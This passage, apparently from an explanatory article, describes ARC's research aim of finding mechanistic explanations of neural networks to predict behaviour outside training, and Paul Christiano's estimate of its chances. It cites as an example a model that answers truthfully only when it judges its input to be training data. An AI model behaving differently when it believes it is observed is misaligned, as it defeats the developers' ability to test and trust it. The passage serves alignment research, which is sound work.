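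ARC is trying to reduce that ignorance by finding mechanistic explanations, which describe how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. It wants to use them to predict what the model will do outside training. Such an explanation might show that a model gives truthful answers only when it classifies its input as training. Developers could then rule out particular kinds of second behaviour without having to find the inputs that trigger them. The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviours themselves, which Christiano considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.
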